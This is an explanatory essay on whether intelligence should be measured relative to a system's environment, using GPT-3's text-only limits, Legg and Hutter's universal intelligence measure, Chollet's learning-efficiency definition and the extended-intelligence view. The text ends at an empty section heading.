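# Comparing intelligence in the real world with intelligence defined only within text

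## What the comparison is about

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The first models to become famous learned from writing alone, with no pictures, no body and no way of trying anything out. They were very good with words but made odd mistakes about ordinary objects. Some people conclude that such a program isn't intelligent, while others reply that these critics are judging it in a world it never had access to. Their disagreement raises a more general question, which also applies to animals and people, of whether we should measure intelligence relative to the environment in which a system operates.

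Sceptics of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in the summer of 2020, liked to ask it whether a mouse is bigger than an elephant, and they called it stupid when the output was yes. Connor Leahy, a machine learning engineer and a founder of the research group EleutherAI, replied on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that November that this is like measuring a fish by its ability to climb. He argued that GPT-3 only had access to a universe of text. That text correlates with the real world because the people who wrote it live there, but it has no space, movement or gravity in it. It seemed wrong to him to train a system on one thing and then fault it for not learning another.

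This account paraphrases a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that itself loosely paraphrases Leahy's remarks, so his own words may differ. The post links to the recording of the episode *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020), four seconds before the chapter listed as "Why is GPT-3 as intelligent as a human", so at least the topic matches.

The mouse and the elephant are a shaky example. When Kevin Lacker (2020) asked GPT-3 which is heavier, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, it answered correctly. It got four out of five such comparisons right, and its one error was to rate a pencil heavier than a toaster. Lacker guessed that probably no web page compares the weights of toasters and pencils. He also warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the wording of the input, so the sceptics may well have seen it get the mouse and the elephant wrong.

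The opposite intuition turned up in a 2023 LessWrong thread, where a newcomer asked why people thought that language models understood anything about the world. A user posting as Random Developer gave a mostly admiring answer, reporting that GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, had written apparently working programs in a programming language the user had only just designed. But the same answer ranked GPT-4 below the average squirrel at solving practical problems. The newcomer then asked, much as Leahy would have, whether the squirrel was better simply because it had trained on practical problems. Random Developer replied that this was partly true, since GPT-4 had never lived in the physical world, but that GPT-4 also kept no memories between conversations and responded more by reflex than by deliberation. Those two defects would hurt a system in a world of pure text, too.

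The comparison between GPT-4 and a squirrel is an opinion, since nobody tested them against each other. Both remarks are about old models, which developers have since replaced several times. The remarks are useful here as arguments, but not as a guide to what a model can do in 2026.

### What a language model does

Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each position in the text, the program takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. More exactly, it lowers the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t and P is the probability the program gave it. −log P is zero when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches zero.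 To produce new text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer text.

This procedure isn't specific to answering questions, so Lacker got answers from GPT-3 by starting the text with five questions and answers that a person had written, on topics such as life expectancy and past presidents. When a new question follows these pairs, the most likely continuation is another answer, even if a person would object to the question. When Lacker asked how many eyes his foot had, the output was two.

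A comment on the LessWrong post *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* draws a general lesson from this sort of thing. The model continues whatever text it has, so a prompt that looks stupid makes a stupid continuation more likely, and it is a mistake to imagine that the software is trying to reason without failure. On this view, some of the famous blunders were decent predictions of how a silly conversation would go. That is a good reason not to read much into one wrong answer. It is also a very accommodating excuse, because it could cover almost any error, and to test it somebody has to ask the same thing again in a more sensible setting. (At prediction itself, the comparison runs the other way: people do worse than even quite small models, as *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports.)

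We can define a system's environment as whatever it receives inputs from and acts on, together with the rules by which its actions have effects. GPT-3 receives text and acts by adding tokens, and the only built-in effect is that each added token becomes part of the next input. During training, its predictions don't have even that effect, because the text is already fixed. A fish that turns left, by contrast, ends up somewhere else. "Universe of text" is therefore a slightly generous description for GPT-3 in training, when text was a source of data and hardly a place to act in. Once people use the model, its environment includes them, since they read the output and may act on it.

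A system is text-only when its training data, inputs and outputs are all text. GPT-3 was text-only. The blog post *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-3 is not grounded in video or physical interaction and so lacks a large amount of context about the world. "Grounding" is the usual word for the connection between a word and what it stands for, whether through perception, action or some other causal link.

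Most of the leading models are no longer limited to text. GPT-4 could already take images as input, and so can the current models in OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude series and Google's Gemini series. Developers commonly run these models inside a harness, which is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The prediction method isn't limited to text either. Engineers have used it on sound, on video and on readings from a robot's joints, with motor commands as the output. Anyone who wants to use Leahy's argument today should therefore first check whether the system in question is limited to text.

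### Three kinds of real-world competence

The claim that language models are good with words but poor with things can refer to a weakness in any of at least three abilities. The first is physical knowledge, which means giving correct answers about objects, space, forces and materials, such as that a toaster outweighs a pencil. The second is digital action, which means changing real affairs through a computer, for example by ordering a toaster. The third is bodily action, which means moving and handling things through a body or a robot, for example by carrying the toaster to the kitchen and plugging it in.

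Bodily action, physical knowledge and the ability to change real affairs don't always occur together. A squirrel is superb at bodily action but can't answer questions. A shop's stock program that reorders toasters whenever fewer than ten remain changes real affairs but has no physical knowledge. A person completely paralyzed below the neck may know a great deal about materials and run a business from a computer, but can't lift a pencil. GPT-3, as Lacker used it, had a patchy sort of physical knowledge and neither of the other two abilities.

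One can test physical knowledge entirely in writing. *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (Collier, Liu and Shareghi, 2022) did this by comparing versions of GPT-3 with human norms on common-sense relations. Such a test doesn't involve handling objects, so being unable to handle them doesn't explain a bad score. Gwern Branwen, in *GPT-3* (2020), thought the model's profile was a new twist on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. In its writing, GPT-3 was good at satire and poetry but struggled with common sense that people find effortless after childhood.

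Whether a model can perform a digital action depends partly on its harness, as one of Lacker's examples shows. He asked GPT-3 for a line of Ruby code that reverses a list, and it produced a correct one. Then he gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse directly, and it returned the right numbers in the wrong order. Nothing in his set-up could run the code. If he had connected the same model to a machine that executes Ruby, the list would have come out right.

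Random Developer explained the squirrel comparison in later comments, saying that squirrels at a bird feeder impress people because they get past one obstacle after another. The equivalent test for an AI was to open and manage a local pizza restaurant, which would mean buying the kitchen equipment, dealing with contractors, choosing recipes, registering the business, getting through inspections and paying the taxes. The AI would be allowed to hire people to serve and clean. Very little of this needs a body, so the comparison is mostly about carrying out a long series of steps, most of which can be done by computer or telephone, and recovering when one goes wrong. Random Developer did not expect the models of the time to manage it, but granted that not every human could run a restaurant either.

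I think this is a better objection than the original one-liner, if only because a system could have excellent physical knowledge and every tool it needs and still fail the restaurant test.

### Fairness and measurement

Leahy's argument contains two claims that are easy to accept together. The fairness claim is that nobody should expect a system to learn what its data lacked. The measurement claim is that a system should be scored within its own environment. An environment-relative measure follows the measurement claim by scoring a system only in the environments that system was built for or has had access to.

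Suppose a woman grew up in a desert, has never seen water deeper than a bucket, and can't swim. It would be unfair to call her a slow learner, since she never had the chance to learn. But someone hiring lifeguards should still give her a zero on a swimming test, because the test correctly measures whether she can swim, and a test on sand would not. The same goes for GPT-3. If someone wants a program to plan the loading of a van, and the program lists pencils as heavier than toasters, the van will be loaded badly whatever the reason for the error.

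If a system trained on text is wrong about how much things weigh, it doesn't follow that the same kind of system would be wrong after training on other data. The fairness claim rules out that inference. Sceptics made it when they treated GPT-3's blunders as proof that the whole approach was hopeless, and Leahy was right to object.

The fairness claim only helps, though, if the data really did lack the thing in question, and this is harder to settle than it looks. Lacker may be right that no page compares toasters with pencils. But plenty of pages give the weight of a toaster, and others the weight of a pencil, and a careful reader could put them together. As for elephants, their size is all over the written record, down to picture books for small children. A sceptic can therefore accept the fairness claim and deny that it covers the case. (Whether text carries enough information about the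 world in general is a dispute of its own.)

Some of GPT-3's other failures can't be excused by its being limited to text. Lacker asked which number comes before 10,000 and got "nine thousand and ninety-nine". He also described a box holding a marble and a paper clip, put in a pencil, took out the marble, and asked what was left. GPT-3 answered a paper clip, leaving out the pencil. The question contained everything needed to answer it, and counting is as clear an example as any of a task that can be done within text. GPT-3 therefore seems to have done badly at tasks within its own domain, though only under one particular prompt. Lacker noted that people had got better results on such number sequences by including solved examples in the prompt.

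The measurement claim needs a further premise, roughly that "intelligence" means how well a system uses what it has access to rather than how much it can get done. There is a decent case for this. We don't judge a French child's mind by a vocabulary test in Korean, and when comparing learners, it makes sense to correct for what each had to learn from.

Yet Leahy, as paraphrased, departs from that premise by granting that GPT-3 is in a sense less intelligent, because its universe is only a messy approximation of ours. Someone who scored systems strictly within their own environments would have no reason to grant this.

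A strict version also makes high scores very easy to get. A pocket calculator performs almost perfectly in an environment that consists of sums, and a thermostat does very well in one with a single temperature and a single switch. We also can't use these scores alone to compare a calculator with a thermostat, or GPT-4 with a squirrel, when each was tested in a different environment. Anyone defending the measurement claim has to add a rule about which environments count and how much weight each gets.

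## Formal definitions that build the environment into intelligence

The best-known rule for deciding which environments count comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It includes every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. In most of them, intelligence was a property of an individual interacting with an environment, was related to success at some goal, and depended on how well the individual could adapt to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program.

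### From the sentence to a formula

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter's long paper on the measure, formalises that sentence piece by piece. The agent and the environment take turns sending symbols: the environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent replies with an action a, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. The agent, written π, is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written μ, also takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

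The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter included it because an agent needs to find out what its goal is. If designers built the goal in, each agent could have only one, and if testers explained the goal in words, they couldn't test animals such as dogs. A reward avoids both problems, and people already train animals this way. In the paper's example, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would work this out after several rounds.

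An agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward there:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Legg and Hutter only admit environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite. A more common method is to shrink rewards by a constant factor at each step, but then the agent gives almost no weight to rewards far in the future. With a factor of 0.95, it plans only about twenty steps ahead, and some tasks need more than that.

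V is a score in a single environment, and the example of Deep Blue shows why Legg and Hutter wanted to include more than one. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A test of only ordinary chess would miss this difference. Legg and Hutter therefore included every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, which was the largest set they thought reasonable. These environments can involve chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't calculate the result.

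There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. To choose the weights, Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. In a test question that gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments have more weight, agents that favor simple explanations will do better on average.

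To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The K of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The K of an environment is likewise the length of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, and Legg and Hutter call the one they choose the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The intelligence of the agent is the weighted sum:

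Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all environments μ in the set

Deep Blue gets a low score on this formula because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. This learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

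Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting those environments.

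### What the formula implies for a text-only system

A text-only system can take part in any environment that puts its observations into text, so the lack of eyes and hands doesn't disqualify it. But Connor Leahy's excuse for GPT-3, that it only had access to a universe of text, makes no difference to the formula. If an agent acts badly in some environment, its V there is low, whatever the reason. Its training isn't part of the test either, because π already includes the effects of what the agent learned or failed to learn beforehand.

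Legg and Hutter also had doubts about tests that only involve text. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney had suggested measuring machine intelligence by how far a program can compress text. This is nearly the same as measuring a language model by its predictions, since a program that gives the next token a probability P can store that token in about −log₂ P bits. In 2007 the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, compared with about 1 bit for people. *Universal Intelligence* objects that a young child knows a good deal about how to interact with the world, but that this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia. Legg and Hutter wrote that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", and they preferred tests in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

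The physical world is only one of the infinitely many environments that Υ sums over, and it has no special status among them, so Υ is not a measure of real-world intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* suggests that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point by comparing the agent with the highest possible Υ to Google's self-driving system. The agent starts out knowing nothing about Earth, so Google's system would be a much better driver, although it would be much worse at almost everything else.

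### A toy example

Suppose there are only two environments, one made of text and one physical. Agent A scores 0.9 in the text environment and 0.1 in the physical one. Agent B scores 0.4 and 0.7. Let w be the weight on text, so that 1 − w is the weight on the physical environment. Then:

A's total = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

B's total = 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.3w

A leads when 0.1 + 0.8w is greater than 0.7 − 0.3w, which means when w is greater than 6/11, or about 0.55.

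| Weight on text | A's total | B's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.50 | A |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 1/3 | 0.37 | 0.60 | B |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |

The top row is the strict environment-relative measure for a system that has only had access to text. It excludes the physical environment, so A's 0.1 there does not count against it.

Legg and Hutter's rule sets w by complexity. Suppose K is 3 for the text environment and 4 for the physical one. The weights are then 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁴ = 1/16. Dividing both by their sum, to make them add up to 1, gives 2/3 and 1/3. (Legg and Hutter don't do this, but it can't change which agent scores higher.) A wins by 0.63 to 0.50. If the two values of K are swapped, the physical environment is simpler by one bit and the weight on text falls to 1/3. B then wins by 0.60 to 0.37, even though neither agent has changed.

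### The choice of reference machine

The swap matters because K depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another that lacks a convenient command. This effect is limited because any general-purpose computer can run a translation program that lets it imitate any other. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program, say c bits, to any K. *Universal Intelligence* relies on this result to call K an excellent universal measure of complexity.

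The result is much less reassuring for ranking agents, however. If K can shift by c bits, each weight can change by a factor of up to 2^c. In the toy example, c = 1 is enough to reverse the ranking, because the weight on text halves and the weight on the physical environment doubles. Translation programs between real computers are generally much longer than one bit.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, conceded that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", partly retracting Hutter's earlier position.

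Their proofs concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had invented earlier. AIXI considers all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, updates those weights as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by construction it gets the highest possible Υ, provided the measure and AIXI use the same reference machine.

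Leike and Hutter then kept AIXI as it was and changed the reference machine behind the measure. They defined a computable environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets 99% of the total weight, leaving 1% for all other environments. Under this measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. By a related construction, they showed that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitable machine.

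A defender of the measure can fairly reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine. They describe how Markus Müller tried to single out machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could also require the chosen machine to have a short translation to some standard machine. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

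When an ideal predictor guesses the next digit of a fixed sequence, a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the predictor sees the right digit after every guess and can correct itself. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions wrongly make an action look disastrous, it never tries that action and never discovers the mistake. A language model in training is like the predictor, because the text supplies the right answer every time. Good performance at predicting text therefore doesn't guarantee that a system would recover from mistaken assumptions once it had to act.

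If one agent scored higher than another in every environment, the weights wouldn't affect which ranked higher. In the toy example, if A had the higher score in both environments, no w could put B ahead. But in the full set, no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that rewards exactly what this agent does at the point where a rival would do something else, and punishes the rival from then on.

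The measure is therefore universal in that it includes every computable environment, but people who apply it can still arrive at different rankings.

### No free lunch

If we avoid this choice by giving every problem the same weight, which is possible when the number of problems is finite, the measure becomes useless. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, covers this case. François Chollet, an AI researcher, explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that, according to the theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when we average over every possible problem.

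For example, a program might see two binary digits and have to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and "switch to the other digit" is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. But if 000 and 111 turn up more often than the rest, "repeat" is the better rule.

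Some critics have argued from the theorem that general intelligence is impossible. *Universal Intelligence* mentions Bruce Edmonds, who used the theorem to argue against the idea of a universal measure. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the theorem assumes equal weights and that theirs are unequal. They left open whether some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can do. Chollet likewise notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are nothing like an equal mix of all possible tasks.

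So the theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems and that a ranking of learners needs unequal weights, but it doesn't help in choosing them. It doesn't show that a system trained on text must fail at physical tasks, or that no system could be good at nearly everything people care about.

### Stating the scope openly

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, had at first defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which leaves open which goals and which environments. In 2010 he proposed to measure intelligence relative to a stated distribution of goals and environments. One can write this as

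Σ p(μ, g) · V(π, μ, g)

where g is a goal, V is now the agent's success at that goal in environment μ, and p is the weight that somebody has decided to put on the pair. Goals are separate from environments here because one kitchen can be a place to cook in or a place to clean.

On this definition, a text-only system has no single level of intelligence. GPT-3 could be both fairly intelligent relative to a mix of writing tasks and very unintelligent relative to a mix of household tasks. Leahy's position amounts to choosing a p that puts all the weight on text, and his opponents choose a different p. The definition doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a p so narrow that a thermostat gets a perfect score, but it makes the choice explicit, so others can object to it. Comparing two systems requires scoring both with the same p.

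Chollet changed both what is measured and the scope. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skills, over a stated scope of tasks. Priors are what is built into a system before it learns anything, and experience is what it has learned from since. He also accounts for how much each task differs from what the system has met before, which he calls generalisation difficulty.

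Chollet's reason is that developers can give a system skill by building the answers in, as they did with Deep Blue, or by supplying so much practice that it needs little ability to generalise. He imagines a program that stores a huge table of situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game. A real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

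Suppose two programs learn to identify the heavier of two objects, and both are right 90% of the time. One needed a million worked examples and the other needed a hundred. They would score the same on a test of skill, but under Chollet's definition the second is more intelligent, other things being equal.

This fits the fairness claim better than Legg and Hutter's formula does. Chollet holds that a test meant for both humans and machines shouldn't depend on knowledge that only humans have acquired. By that standard, Kevin Lacker's question about toasters and pencils was a poor test of GPT-3's intelligence. But the same standard removes most of the evidence in GPT-3's favour. A model that has taken in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime has had enormous experience, so its skill at writing satire counts for less. On this view, we would have to test a text-only system's intelligence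 by giving it a kind of task that was new to it and to its developers, and seeing how much practice it needed. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles for this purpose.

He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He thinks the only sensible scope at present is the range of tasks within human experience. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but would be helpless on the surface of Venus, so fitness is general only within a human range. Thinking is limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence must take human tasks as its reference.

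*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue commenting on Chollet, accepts that learning efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that this is all we ordinarily mean by the word. Someone who learned slowly but now solves hard problems with ease would normally count as intelligent too.

### A recent review

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six kinds of definition to find one that would work for both humans and AI. He judged them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: whether a definition stays close to how people already use the word, is exact, is fruitful for science, and is simple.

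Chen treats Legg and Hutter's definition as part of a family that explains intelligence by the relation between an agent and its environment. In a 2018 survey of experts on nine definitions, the one with the most support was Pei Wang's, which belongs to this family and defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. 56% agreed or strongly agreed with it. Chen finds such definitions admirably simple but too broad. Viruses that infect several species are well adapted, and so are tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure, but hardly anyone would call them intelligent. He adds that adaptation has more to do with reacting to the present than with planning. Finally, some of these definitions treat intelligence as varying with the environment and require summing it over all environments, but nobody can list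 every environment or test an agent in each.

The first two objections are stronger against definitions of intelligence as adaptation than against Legg and Hutter's formula. A tardigrade would get very little reward in the game with the coins, or in most of the other environments in the sum. The formula also rewards planning, because V includes all later rewards. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then get a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom. The objection about testing is much harder to answer, and Legg and Hutter had already admitted that any real test could only use a finite sample of environments.

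Chen also objects to defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Children learn faster than adults in many ways, so by that definition human intelligence would decline with age. Two students' learning curves can cross, which makes it unclear who learns more efficiently. These objections are reasonable, but Chen describes Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data, when Chollet's complaint was that unlimited data lets developers produce skill without intelligence.

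The definition Chen prefers combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. If two people both predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, he thinks a definition based on prediction alone would miss the difference between them. This is close to the question about language models, which do nothing but predict in training. Chen doesn't pursue the text-only case, however, because he assumes that the AI systems in his comparison can perceive and move much as humans can.

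### Which environments ought to count

Carnap thought it made more sense to ask whether a definition of this sort is satisfactory for some purpose than whether it is right or wrong. The same seems true of the choice of environments. A publisher looking for an editing program has good reason to set w close to 1, and a removal firm to set it close to 0. Someone who wants to know how much a system could change the world might put a lot of weight on digital action, which the toy example leaves out. Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is subjective. Legg and Hutter tried to derive the weights from computation alone, but the weights still depend on the choice of a reference machine.

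The dispute between Leahy and the sceptics is partly of this kind. They could agree on every answer GPT-3 gave and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent, because they weigh text and the physical world differently. Better tests could correct any of the four scores in the toy example and show whether high scores in text tend to go with high scores elsewhere, but they couldn't determine w, which depends on what someone wants the measure for.

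## Does intelligence belong to the system or to the system in its setting?

Legg and Hutter, Goertzel and Chollet disagree about which environments to count, but all of them give the score to the agent. A more radical view is that the agent is the wrong thing to score. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, a combination they call an agent-in-context. The context can include physical surroundings, other agents, tools and language. Put briefly, their argument is:

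1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. When the context changes, an agent's performance generally doesn't survive.
3. A thing has a disposition only if, as it actually is, it would respond in the right way when the occasion came.
4. An agent without a suitable context would not perform, so the disposition belongs to the agent-in-context.

A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen. Barack and Jaegle allow dispositions to come in degrees, so a person who makes bad pancakes can still make pancakes. But they also set a minimum, so a rock doesn't count as even a terrible tennis player, because it has no potential for tennis.

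They use a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket to show how a whole can have a disposition that its parts lack. If the three are properly connected, a bulb will light when someone screws it in. The battery drives the current, the wire carries it, and the socket passes it to the bulb. No two of these parts can light a bulb without the third, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit. On this view, an agent is like the battery, which contributes something essential but can't do the task on its own.

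Barack and Jaegle's human example adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. It involves three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto leaves a Manhattan hotel for the Metropolitan Museum. He wanders and backtracks but eventually arrives, because the street grid limits his possible routes. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there much faster. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. The men's results differ because of the grid and the notebook.

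In a simulation, Wakeling and Bak (2001), *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, had 251 small neural networks play a game in which each player picks one of two groups and the smaller group wins. One network that could remember three past rounds, playing against 250 that could remember two, chose correctly about 99.8% of the time. In another game, the networks' memories ranged from one round to eight, and none of them won even half the time, which was worse than they would have done by tossing coins. A network with a memory of three had the same design in both games, and only its rivals were different.

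### Where the system ends

The second premise therefore seems sound, but the step to the conclusion is easier to dispute. Sugar dissolves only in a liquid, yet we call the sugar itself soluble. Barack and Jaegle raise a version of this objection themselves, noting that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They respond by adding a condition that excludes from the system anything an agent needs for every type of task, as Otto needs oxygen, but allows what it needs for a particular type of task to count as part of the system.

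Suppose Notto starts using his notebook for recipes, phone numbers and sums as well. The notebook is now more like oxygen, so on this view it seems, oddly, to stop being part of the system because it has become more useful. Barack and Jaegle do concede that the boundary may be vague and that their conditions won't settle every case.

The circuit has a similar problem. The light depends on the bulb as much as on the wire, but the bulb counts as the stimulus while the wire counts as part of the circuit. One could also say that the wire and socket are disposed to light a bulb when someone adds a bulb and a battery. Both descriptions predict the same events. For measurement, then, it matters little whether the disposition belongs to the system or to the system in its setting, as long as anyone who calls a system intelligent also states the conditions. Barack and Jaegle come close to this view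 when they treat "A is intelligent" as shorthand for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is a context that suits A.

For language models, where to draw the system's boundary is a practical question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus its harness. The harness keeps records for the model, much as the notebook does for Notto. A test of such a system scores the model and harness together. To find out how much the model contributes, a tester has to run the same model in a different harness, or a different model in the same one.

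### Three consequences

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is context-bound, task-particular and incommensurable. It is context-bound because an agent's performance depends on where we assess it, and task-particular because a change of context can change the task itself, as allowing a calculator changes a maths exam. It is incommensurable because agents in different contexts face different tasks, so no single scale ranks them all.

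They illustrate this with two toolmakers. Fred is a master maker of stone axes in the Mousterian culture of the Stone Age. George lives in the year 3000 and, not very attentively, pushes a few buttons to start a process that makes far better tools than Fred's. George would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test but lose to him on a test of what it took to live in Fred's time. Raising both from infancy in George's city wouldn't give a neutral answer either, because Fred succeeded partly through his ability to submit to a master for years, which might be of no use in George's world.

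Incommensurability still allows some comparisons. Barack and Jaegle accept that Otto with a notebook navigates better than Otto without one, because they have fixed a task and a way of counting successes. They also accept comparisons on a set of tests, provided nobody mistakes the set for tasks in general. They reject a ranking that doesn't depend on how anyone chooses and weights the tests, and for the same reason they call artificial general intelligence in the strict sense impossible.

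This supports Connor Leahy's objection to judging GPT-3 as if it lived among mice and elephants. But if there is no common scale, nobody can say that GPT-3 is as intelligent as a human, which was the topic of that chapter of the podcast.

Another reply is that everyday comparisons don't need a perfect scale. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) says that arguments about greater intelligence only require intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". That seems right for lopsided cases, such as a person and a tick, but it helps less with GPT-4 and a squirrel, because each is far better than the other at something.

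### An ant, a pair of scissors and a tick

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated a related idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with an ant crossing a beach on its way home. The ant's path is irregular and complex, but the ant is only heading roughly homeward and going around obstacles, so most of the complexity comes from the beach. Simon thought much human behaviour might be complex for the same reason. Anyone who judges a mind by how complex its behaviour looks could therefore be crediting it with complexity that comes from its surroundings.

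Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the actor's computational ability as the other. Studying one blade doesn't explain how scissors cut. In Wakeling and Bak's simulation, both the environment and the agent's ability mattered. The rivals made a huge difference to the network with a memory of three. But the agent was the limit when a network with a memory of eight played against 250 with a memory of four. It couldn't beat coin-tossing because it had only 48 internal units to deal with 256 possible inputs. Simon's comparison therefore supports Barack and Jaegle's second premise better than their conclusion, since it leaves the actor with abilities of its own.

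In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that animals in the same place can live in different worlds. He used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives and acts in it. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it senses butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a bare patch of skin to pierce. The colours and sounds of the forest are not part of its world.

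Leahy's "universe of text" is a sort of *Umwelt*, but an incomplete one. Each of the tick's signals prompts an action, whereas GPT-3 had nothing to act on during training. The tick also doesn't need to know about the rest of the forest, but people constantly ask language models about things outside text.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

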